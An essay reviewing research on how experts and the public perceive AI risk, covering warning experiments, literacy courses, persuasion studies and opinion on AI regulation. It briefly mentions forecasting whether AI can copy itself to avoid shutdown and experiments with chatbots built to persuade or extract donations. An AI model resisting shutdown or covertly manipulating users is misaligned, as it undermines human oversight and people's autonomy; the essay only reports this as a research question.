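Some experts doubt that present methods can lead to AGI. One of Field's participants wrote that neural techniques, including the language models behind chatbots, could never produce it, and only 27% of his sample thought existing methods could. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doubt comes from technical knowledge, and learning more safety terms would not remove it.

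AI researchers' forecasts can change quickly. Taken together, the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' 2022 survey saw a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Sceptics could still be right that AI won't cause a catastrophe, but a forecast that moved 13 years between surveys is a weak reason for confidence.

Another objection is that intelligence doesn't bring goals with it. One participant called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal", meaning that a system can have a lot of one without the other, and said language models have no motivations of their own. Safety researchers would reply that instrumental convergence applies to any system with a task, even one with no wish to survive. Developers now build language models into agents that pursue tasks over many steps, so describing the model alone isn't enough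 to predict how such an agent will behave.

Some comments were about the style of argument. One participant objected that the author of a text had extended a trend line as if nothing could ever slow it down. By that logic, the participant wrote, transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. It is hard to say which starting point is better, because nobody has yet seen what happens when machines become more capable than people.

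Many experts worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI itself. One of Field's participants thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another mentioned slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

O'Donovan and colleagues found the same priorities among 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% were most worried about aligning or controlling AI.

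Researchers outside the 3% may still think extinction is possible. One who sees a 5% chance of it may worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities, and between 41% and 51% of their participants, depending on the wording, gave extinction or a similar loss of human power a chance of at least 10%. The two surveys measure different things, and both had low response rates (8% and 15%).

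Researchers' worries were linked to whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Of those who did, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the top worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. It makes sense to worry about exaggerated claims if you think AGI may never arrive, and about losing control of it if you think it certainly will. This difference could persist even if every researcher knew all four safety terms.

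### Where the arguments diverge

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the exact points on which people with opposite views of AI risk contradict each other. They used 2018–2026 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series whose guests include many AI researchers. They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its supporting claims, and to fill in claims that the guest seemed to take for granted. The models also labelled each claim as a current fact, a forecast, a statement about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment.

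The models then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and picked out pairs of claims that could not both be true. If guests disagreed about each kind of claim in proportion to how often they made it, about 39% of the basic disagreements would be over current facts. The actual share was 19%. Another 40% were about cause and effect (29% expected), 26% were about forecasts (11% expected), and only 11% were about values. Optimists and pessimists mostly agree about what AI is like now and that extinction would be terrible, but disagree about what will happen and why.

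LeCun argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will emerge gradually, giving people time to develop safety measures. He also expects good AI systems to protect us from bad ones, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email, and points out that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single error for a century or more, and that people would have no chance to try again after an existential catastrophe.

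Both experts understand the basic concepts, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Past countermeasures support LeCun's position only if people could recover from such a failure.

Koçak and colleagues describe the central disagreement about existential risk among all the guests as "design versus emergence". Optimists think of AI as something its makers design, so it will lack the drives that animals evolved. Pessimists expect unforeseen abilities and goals to emerge. This distinction is close to the tool and agent views that Field found. The similarity is decent evidence for it because the two studies used very different methods. But podcast guests are not typical experts, and people invited to argue in public may have clearer and more extreme views than their colleagues. The method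 also relies on language models to infer what speakers left unsaid, although two people checked the arguments extracted for a sample of thirty speakers.

Disagreements about causes and forecasts should shrink as evidence comes in, but this may take a long time. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a real demonstration would affect them much more than another theoretical argument. But the organisers calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

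Much of the remaining disagreement concerns dates far beyond 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome over the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%. Severe outcomes included extinction, a major fall in population and widespread misery.

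## What happens when people are told about the risks

Field's reading experiment and eight weeks of debate organised by the Forecasting Research Institute hardly changed what experts and forecasters thought about catastrophic risk. Most people have heard much less about AI's dangers, so new information might change their views more. Researchers can tell whether the information caused a change by choosing at random who receives it.

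But people can become more worried without becoming more accurate. Of the three invented chatbot users, Tom underestimated his risk, Priya overestimated hers and Maria judged hers correctly. A warning that worried all three would make Tom more accurate but Priya and Maria less accurate.

### Risk messages for health chatbots

Many chatbots display a short notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fuller warning does more for people looking for health information. They randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group, of 116 people, saw only the usual notice. The other 384 people first went through a series of cards. Each card described a risk and showed a health conversation in which a chatbot's answer was flawed in that way. In one conversation, a person who wanted to start a family with a "partner"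 got advice for "you and your husband".

The four groups that saw cards differed in two ways. Some people saw risks from a general list, and others saw risks specific to health. Some also saw cards explaining the features of language models that cause these risks, such as generating text by probability.

Everyone then read the same five conversations with ChatGPT, on subjects from high blood sugar to loneliness, and rated how much they trusted such tools for health information. Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who hadn't. Health-specific risks lowered trust more than general ones did, while the explanations of how language models work made no clear difference.

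The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health information. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

The average seems to have stayed flat because confidence fell among some participants and rose among others. Participants had answered two test questions about language models at the start. In the group without cards, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were surest about when to rely on them. Rough calculations from the published results suggest that, among people who got both questions wrong, the cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points and confidence by a little over half a point. Among people who got both right, trust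 fell by only 0.1 points and confidence rose by about a quarter of a point.

Zhou and colleagues hoped confidence would rise, but a fall is probably an improvement for someone who knows little about chatbots yet feels sure about when to rely on them. However, this analysis was exploratory, and the spread of scores implies that only about 20 people in the group without cards got both questions wrong.

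The experiment didn't test whether people relied on chatbots at the right times, so it can't show that their judgment improved. The comments suggest that some people learned something and others were misled. One participant saw what was wrong with some of the chatbot's answers only after reading the cards. Another took a privacy example to mean that an AI had found a real person's medical records. Some said the examples were worse than anything they had seen from their own chatbot. They may have been right, since the general list of risks dates from 2021, before ChatGPT came out. A warning based on old faults could make people trust a better system too little.

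Participants also disagreed about whom the risks concerned. Some felt they already understood the dangers and worried about other users instead. One was not very concerned personally but did "have concern for others". Fewer recognised that the risks could apply to them. The researchers did not report how many people gave each answer. A careful user may be right to feel safer than most, but a warning won't change people's behaviour if they all think it is meant for someone else.

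The cards made chatbots less attractive, compared with an ordinary web search, for medical questions and for help with living with a condition or impairment. They reduced chatbots' appeal little or not at all for companionship, the only task for which all five groups preferred a chatbot to a search. This pattern is appropriate if factual errors are the main danger, but if the worst harm falls on people who confide in a chatbot when they are lonely, the warning had the least effect on the most dangerous use.

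Participants saw the cards once and gave their ratings in the same session, which took 24 minutes on average. Their trust might have recovered by the next day.

### Political content and headlines

Barisione, Rama and Marolla (2025), in *Between AI fear and digital agency*, studied the risk that generative AI will blur the line between real and synthetic content, spread misinformation and destabilise democracy. In their online survey experiment with 1,800 people, those who used social media more or were more skilled with technology saw less risk. Exposure to political content made with AI raised concern, especially among people who were less familiar with AI.

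The least informed people in the health experiment started out the most trusting, so the warning brought their views closer to everyone else's. In the political experiment, the people least familiar with AI were already the most worried, so their stronger reaction probably moved them further from everyone else. In both experiments, the people who knew least changed their views most. This could be because they learned more, since one example adds little for someone who has seen dozens, or because people without firm opinions are easier to influence.

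Barisione and colleagues warn that tech-savvy people may underestimate AI's threats to society because they are overconfident, while less experienced people may overestimate them out of fear and exclusion from digital life. Both seem plausible. For example, someone who spots fakes easily may feel safe, even though she is affected when other voters are fooled. Xue and colleagues found that people who used generative AI more were better at identifying AI videos but also more overconfident, so even skilled people may underestimate the threats.

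The ratings can't show which group is wrong, because nobody has a reliable figure for how much AI-made political content harms democracy. Tech-savvy people may have reacted less because they dismissed a real danger, or because they had already allowed for it before the survey. The experiment also measured a reaction within a survey, which may not last.

News about AI can also shift concern towards a particular risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to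 cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, as some critics fear. After reading about existential risk, people still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. In one experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but the next experiment did not replicate this result.

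Five headlines contain very little evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction, and ChatGPT had also rewritten them to be similar in style. The rise of a quarter of a point is therefore better evidence that ratings move easily than that people became better informed. A survey during a week of alarming news could find more concern than one a month later, even if people had learned nothing in between.

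### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

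In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 gave a higher answer after the event, 6 a lower one and 54 the same one.

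| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The same people answered twice in one evening, so the rise can't come from a different mix of people and is unlikely to come from a change in the news. Something about the event probably changed their answers, but without a control group, we can't tell whether it was the arguments, the mood in the room or a wish to give the answer the speaker seemed to want. Anonymous polling should have reduced that last effect. Soares had an interest in the result as both the speaker and a co-author.

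A good comparison would be a second audience, chosen at random from the same group of people, that hears an equally skilled speaker argue that the risk is low. If newcomers' estimates fell by 12 points in that audience, we would learn more from the first result about persuasion than about the strength of Soares's case.

The audience had also chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title. Its average estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023. So we can't infer from this result how the general public would react. People with no interest in the subject might ignore the arguments, or might change their estimates more because the arguments are new to them. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points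 instead of 6.4.

People also became more confident in their estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and confidence rose by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares suggest that people gained clarity and updated their beliefs. But a fluent speaker can make listeners more confident even when the speaker is wrong, much as longer chatbot explanations did in the experiments Koch describes.

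Before the talk, how much people had heard about the arguments was not significantly related to their estimates of the risk. Afterwards, people who had heard more gave lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25), because newcomers had become more worried while the self-described experts had barely changed their estimates. Someone who surveyed the audience only after the talk might have wrongly concluded that familiarity makes people blind to the risk.

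Nobody can check these estimates against the true probability, so the results show that people's concern changed, but not that their estimates became better calibrated. The researchers ran the second survey the same evening and did not follow up after that.

### Courses on AI

A course lasts longer than a talk and usually covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a free online course that ran from April to June 2025, mostly for people in Cyprus and Greece. Its eight units covered subjects such as machine learning, bias, privacy and the European Union's AI law. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished and rated their attitudes on five-point scales before and after the course.

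Average agreement with twelve positive statements, such as "AI is exciting", rose from 3.79 to 3.87. The increase was statistically significant but very small, as if one participant in thirteen had marked every statement one step higher. Average agreement with eight negative statements barely changed, from 2.73 to 2.76. The only one that changed significantly was "Organizations use AI unethically", which rose from 3.66 to 3.81. One significant result among eight could be due to chance, but this one is fairly believable because the course covered ethical problems.

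After learning about AI, people were slightly more enthusiastic about it and about as worried as before. This counts somewhat against both the knowledge deficit model and risk blindness, since under either one, learning about AI should make it seem less dangerous. The evidence is limited because there was no control group, about half of those who registered dropped out, and most of those who finished had a master's degree and already liked AI. The statements also measure general attitudes, which are only a rough substitute for ratings of particular risks.

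Participants rated their own AI literacy higher after the course (4.06, up from 3.78). They also did well on quizzes after each unit, but they hadn't taken the same quizzes beforehand, so it isn't clear how much they learned. The final survey came at the end of the course, so any later change is unknown.

Other courses also measured confidence without checking whether it was justified. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) compared matched answers from 26 people and reports that their confidence in detecting a chatbot's false statements rose by 1.20 points, the largest gain among eight skills. Giving them texts with planted errors would have shown whether they had become better at detecting false statements. *The World of AI* (2025) describes a course for first-year engineering students, who rated how well it had helped them overcome fears of losing jobs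 to AI. Asking this implies that the fears are mistaken, although some may be justified.

### Two hours with a chatbot

Using AI can also change people's sense of its risks, without anyone telling them about its dangers. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, randomly gave 212 university students a GPT chatbot to use while they studied Python programming or game theory. Another 106 studied without AI. All the students rated several risks of using AI in education before and after the sessions, which lasted up to about two hours.

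Concern about inaccurate answers fell among students with the chatbot, compared with those without it. This supports the idea that familiarity reduces worry, and it is better evidence than the surveys of frequent users because the students did not choose whether to have access. Concern that AI reduces contact with other people hardly changed. Concern about relying on AI too much rose more among students who copied the chatbot's answers or did the assignment without it than among those who tried problems themselves or checked its answers.

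Unusually, there is some information about how accurate the AI was. The model answered almost all the Python problems correctly, so students had good reason to worry less about errors in that assignment. In game theory, it made enough mistakes that 24 of 158 students worked with it mainly by correcting them. Yet concern about accuracy also fell among students who mostly copied answers or did not use the chatbot during the assignment. These students had done little to check whether it was right, so although their concern may have fallen to a reasonable level, checking was probably not the reason.

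The same session made some students less worried about errors and more worried about dependence. A single average of all their risk ratings could have shown no change. Yi and colleagues surveyed the students straight after the exam that ended the session, so the study doesn't show how months of use would affect these worries.

### Whether warnings change what people do

A warning is more useful if it helps people when they face the risk. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with a chatbot meant to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

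Without the warning, people's views moved about 8 points out of 100 toward the side the chatbot argued for. The warning roughly halved this shift. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not significant. The health cards, by contrast, had lowered overall trust in chatbots for health information.

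The chatbot in this experiment did have a hidden aim, so it made sense for people to be more guarded. But every participant talked to a chatbot with that aim, so someone who ignored everything it wrote, including accurate facts, would have counted as the best protected. To test whether people's trust is well calibrated, researchers would also have to give the warning to people who talk to an honest, balanced chatbot and see whether they still learn from it. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. They measured views immediately after the conversation.

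In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried a longer lesson on 274 Americans. Half played the part of a language model in training, for example by choosing the most likely next word, and the others watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then met one of three chatbots, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had played the training game.

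People who had played the game were persuaded less often in all three situations, including the appeal for the children's charity, so some of the effect may be a general resistance to requests. The amounts people paid are weak evidence of better judgment. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had played the game gave more to the charity than the others ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game may have changed who refused.

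Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 after the game and by nearly as much after the history video, perhaps because both covered AI's limits. The evaluations of the Harvard talk and the Cypriot course surveyed only their own audiences. If Fan and colleagues had likewise surveyed only the people who played the game, they would have attributed the loss of trust to the game, without seeing that trust fell nearly as much after the video.

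## What the findings mean for AI policy and public education

Warnings and courses can shift people's opinions of AI a little, but governments have to make policy for a public that is already worried. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that in September 2026, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An even larger share, 86%, supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Thirty percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

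People can be concerned about a threat without expecting it to happen. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey in which 1,099 Americans rated their agreement with the statement that AI "is likely to cause human extinction". The average was 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, which leans slightly towards disagreement. Opinion may have changed since then, but the difference between asking about concern and asking about likelihood probably matters more.

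Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys with randomly chosen participants to see how much the wording matters. Fewer people give a positive answer when they can choose a middle one, which 37% did in Pew's June survey. But all five surveys found more negative than positive views, and strong feelings were mostly negative. In one survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

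Wording also affects how partisan the issue looks. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. In Pew's survey, as Roser reports, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of 7 points.

None of these figures shows whether the worried people know a lot or a little about AI.

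### Knowledge and support for rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report the largest study to connect tested knowledge of AI with support for regulating it. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

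The knowledge test had three questions. Participants had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) as a consequence that people fear. The 23% who got all three right counted as having high knowledge. The researchers then estimated how each trait related to support for regulation, holding the other traits constant.

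| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation (1–7) |
|---|---|
| High knowledge, compared with low | +0.26 |
| AI is more of a risk, compared with more of an opportunity | +0.63 |
| Neither, compared with more of an opportunity | −0.21 |
| High education, compared with low | +0.66 |
| High income, compared with low | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over, compared with 18–34 | +0.60 |

Among people who gave similar risk ratings, those who knew more about AI wanted somewhat more regulation. The difference was 0.26 of a step on the scale, as if about one in four of the more knowledgeable group had answered one step higher. If knowledge also makes people see less risk, as the German studies suggest, it could indirectly reduce their support for regulation. But to cancel the difference, knowledge would have to move about two in five people from seeing AI as a risk to seeing it as an opportunity, a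 much larger shift than any course or warning has produced.

The test is a weak measure of knowledge, however. Someone who follows the news could get full marks without knowing how a model learns, and one of the three questions is about a danger of AI. About 39% of participants also failed a fairly demanding attention check. People who click at random will usually miss at least one knowledge question, and their ratings will average around the middle of the scale, well below 5.28. Careless answers could therefore create part of the link between knowledge and support, and could also explain why people who chose the midpoint on risk wanted the least regulation. All the traits together explained only 15% of the variation in support, so people's support for regulation depends mostly on other things.

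Bullock and colleagues did not test knowledge, but they measured perceived risk in more detail, using four statements about harm. They also distinguished support for slowing AI development from support for banning some kinds of AI, such as AI smarter than humans. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. These links are strong, but the questions about risk and policy overlap. Someone who thinks AI will probably cause human extinction is unlikely to oppose a ban on building AI smarter than humans.

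People who more often came across AI, or news about it, were less supportive of slowing it down (a correlation of −0.21) and of bans (−0.12). Only the link with slowing it down remained after adjustment for traits such as age and gender. The measure combines using AI with hearing about it, so it can't show which of the two matters.

A third study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Participants rated how well informed they felt about AI and said whether there should be legal requirements for it. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend directly on which others. Awareness of the European Union's planned rules depended mainly on whether people looked for information about AI. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people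 thought the EU's plans were adequate, and on their politics.

The researchers assumed that information can shape people's perceptions of AI but not the reverse. This makes their network model easier to interpret, but it means the model can't show whether worried people go looking for information.

| Study | Tested knowledge | Self-rated knowledge | Use of AI | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
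| Lundgren and Tallberg | Three questions | No | No | One scale from opportunity to risk |
| Bullock and colleagues | No | No | Combined with exposure to news | Four statements about harm |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | No | One question | No, only media, conversations and searches | Risk, opportunity or both, and specific fears |

None of the three studies measured all four. This is a serious gap because tested and self-rated knowledge are barely related. People who score well on a test might want more regulation while people who rate their own knowledge highly want less, so a government that relied on a survey with only one of these measures could get either answer, depending on which one the survey used. The studies also didn't compare people's confidence with their performance, so they can't show whether overconfident people want weaker rules.

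### Would education remove public concern?

Companies and officials sometimes take the deficit model a step further and assume that better information will win people's support for a technology. There is a reasonable case for this with AI. Tully and colleagues found that people with higher test scores feared AI less, and some fears rest on mistakes. One participant in the health chatbot experiment thought an AI had found a real person's medical records, a mistake that an hour of teaching could correct.

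But education seems to do little to reduce concern in general. People who completed the online course in Cyprus and Greece were about as worried afterwards as before. In the seven-country survey, better-educated people and those who knew more about AI wanted more regulation, so education probably didn't make them want less.

The trend in the United States also counts against the deficit model. When Pew first asked in 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By 2026, Roser notes, the ratio was more than five to one, even though chatbots had spread. Pew changed the introduction to its question after 2021, which could explain part of the rise.

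Much of the concern is also about people rather than technology. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can't learn from a lesson on neural networks whether a company's leaders are honest or what criminals will do. AI experts, who already understand the technology, thought criminal misuse was even more likely than the German public did.

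In a British survey reported by DIGIT, 67% of people said they had encountered AI-related harm at least a few times, most often false information, financial fraud or deepfakes. Some of them may have blamed AI for an ordinary scam. Still, people who have lost money to a cloned voice have learned something about AI that an engineer may not know.

Information can even increase support for regulation among people who already know a lot about technology. Bullock and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support among people with more knowledge of technology. These people may have found it easier to imagine how software could do people's jobs.

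Campaigners for stricter rules can also rely too much on public ignorance in their arguments. Center for AI Policy's *The AI Knowledge Paradox* (2025) starts from the finding that people who know less about AI can be more willing to use it. The group, which campaigned for AI safety laws in Washington, concluded that America's biggest consumers of AI are the least likely to be well informed. It therefore called for transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory safety plans. The conclusion goes too far, because the reanalysis by Inouzhe Valdes found no clear link between low knowledge and use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT. The proposals may still be good, since an engineer who reports a dangerous fault needs protection whether or not customers understand AI.

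Education is a good way to correct particular mistakes about AI, but it probably won't make the public comfortable with the technology. A government that judges courses by how much they reduce concern may reward those that leave out the real problems.

### Should the people who know AI best decide how much risk is acceptable?

Experts have a good claim to influence over AI policy. They know which faults are common, including some, such as bias, that the public seems to overlook. Most airline passengers would want experts, rather than a popular vote, to decide how often engines are inspected. If laypeople set the rules for AI, they might restrict harmless products and ignore dangerous ones.

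Judging how large a risk is differs from deciding whether to accept it. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Expertise helps with estimating both, but the definition doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose engineers estimate that self-driving buses would kill two people a year in a city where human drivers now kill three. The engineers may be the best people to make that estimate, but they have no special authority on whether the city should accept those two deaths, put its drivers out of work, or spend more on a safer system.

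An experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg gives some evidence that priorities depend on more than knowledge. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each aimed at public safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Participants chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The gap was similar whether or not participants passed the knowledge test.

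Social position made more difference. The researchers compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the first group. This comparison wasn't planned in advance. The knowledge test was also easy, so people with real expertise might differ from everyone else. But if well-off professionals care less about safety because they expect to gain more from innovation, a panel of AI experts would probably share that bias, since most experts are well-off professionals.

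It is also unclear which experts should decide. Yampolskiy and LeCun would set very different limits on AI development, and machine learning experts often know little about safety research. Most Americans would not trust a decision made by the companies that employ many of the best engineers. Leaving the decision to governments alone would not solve this problem either. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of public opinion research, found that people generally want AI to be managed carefully but often have only low to moderate trust in either companies or governments to do it well.

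Letting experts decide wouldn't necessarily lead to weak rules, since experts told Pew that they too worried regulation would fall short. It makes sense for experts to estimate the risks and publish their disagreements. Elected governments should then decide which risks to accept, after hearing from the people who would bear them, because voters can remove a government that decides badly.

### Do people who see less risk want less regulation?

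In the seven-country survey, people who saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk were, on average, less supportive of regulation. Among Americans, perceived risk was strongly linked to support for bans. This makes sense, because rules have drawbacks and there is little reason to accept them if nothing is likely to go wrong. A company that wanted lighter rules might reasonably try to lower perceived risk.

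Many people who see little danger in AI still want rules for it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 25% of Americans were not concerned about a threat to human survival, while 86% supported independent safety standards. These percentages add up to 111, so at least 11% of Americans must belong to both groups, which is at least 44% of the unconcerned. By the same calculation, at least 64% of the unconcerned think it important to establish "guardrails", as 91% of all Americans do. The true shares are probably higher, because these minimums assume that everyone who didn't support the rules was unconcerned. Some of these people may worry about fraud or privacy instead of extinction, but even among the 34% of Americans who expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, at least 59% must support safety standards.

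People may even see little risk because they expect rules to protect them. Most passengers board a plane without fear, but they would be far more nervous if nobody inspected it. In the British survey reported by DIGIT, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022/23. If Britain passed strict laws and people relaxed, the same people would see little risk and strongly support regulation. Their low perceived risk would not justify repealing the laws.

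Support also depends on the type of rule. A person who thinks AI is mostly safe has a good reason to oppose a ban but may welcome a safety test. Bullock and colleagues asked mostly about slowing and banning AI, where we would expect perceived risk to matter most. They also found that, at the same level of perceived risk, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of slowing AI down and of bans, while people who trusted AI technologies more were less supportive of both.

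Researchers disagree about whether political ideology affects support for AI regulation. Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, found that the main predictor of support was whether people favoured free markets or state intervention. Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no effect of ideology, although they measured it with questions on similar subjects, such as public ownership and income equality. This may be because they asked only whether AI "requires regulation", and someone who favours free markets can agree with that while imagining very light rules. The Spanish study asked about regulation to reduce social, economic and ethical risks, which sounds more like state intervention.

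A low risk rating is therefore a poor guide to what a person wants from government. Pollsters would learn more by asking directly about particular rules and their drawbacks, as Quinnipiac did when it mentioned slower development.

### Different uses of AI

People may also want different things for different uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports results from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. About 42,000 adults in 29 countries answered questions about three uses of AI.

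| | Average of 29 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Worried that machines and AI will take over many jobs within ten years | about 60% | about 68% |
| Uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car | 57% | above average |
| Uncomfortable with a robot performing an operation on them | about half | close to average |

Bautista and colleagues conclude that reactions to AI depend on what it is used for, but the averages are only modest evidence for this. Average responses to driverless cars and robotic surgery differ by only a few points, and the question about jobs measures worry for society rather than personal comfort. The same people could also be uncomfortable with every use. Researchers could use the existing data to test this by checking how often people who reject driverless cars accept robotic surgery.

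The differences between countries are more informative, because they suggest that both a general attitude to AI and the particular use matter. Americans are close to average on surgery, though they should be above average on all three questions if they simply disliked AI more than other people do. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with AI in both cars and surgery. Concern about all three uses was highest in the Philippines, where about 82% were worried about jobs, compared with 43% in Finland.

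Country accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in answers to each question. The rest was among people in the same country, so a national average is a poor predictor of any one citizen's answers. The interviews took place between late 2022 and early 2026, and some of the earliest participants may never have used a chatbot.

In regulating AI, people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred safety to innovation about as strongly for the workplace as for policing and war. Their views on who should be in charge varied more by use. They preferred governments to technology firms for policing and war, but had no clear preference for the workplace. Their preference for international rules was strongest for war, where one country's weapons threaten another. People might therefore support a single safety standard for all uses but not a single regulator.

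### The duty to teach AI literacy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to teach people about AI. Article 4 covers "providers", which develop AI systems or have them developed and put them on the market under their own name, and "deployers", which use AI systems professionally. The 2024 version, which SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) reproduces, required both to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

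The EU has since weakened this duty. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Organisations now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI, and whom they will use it on.

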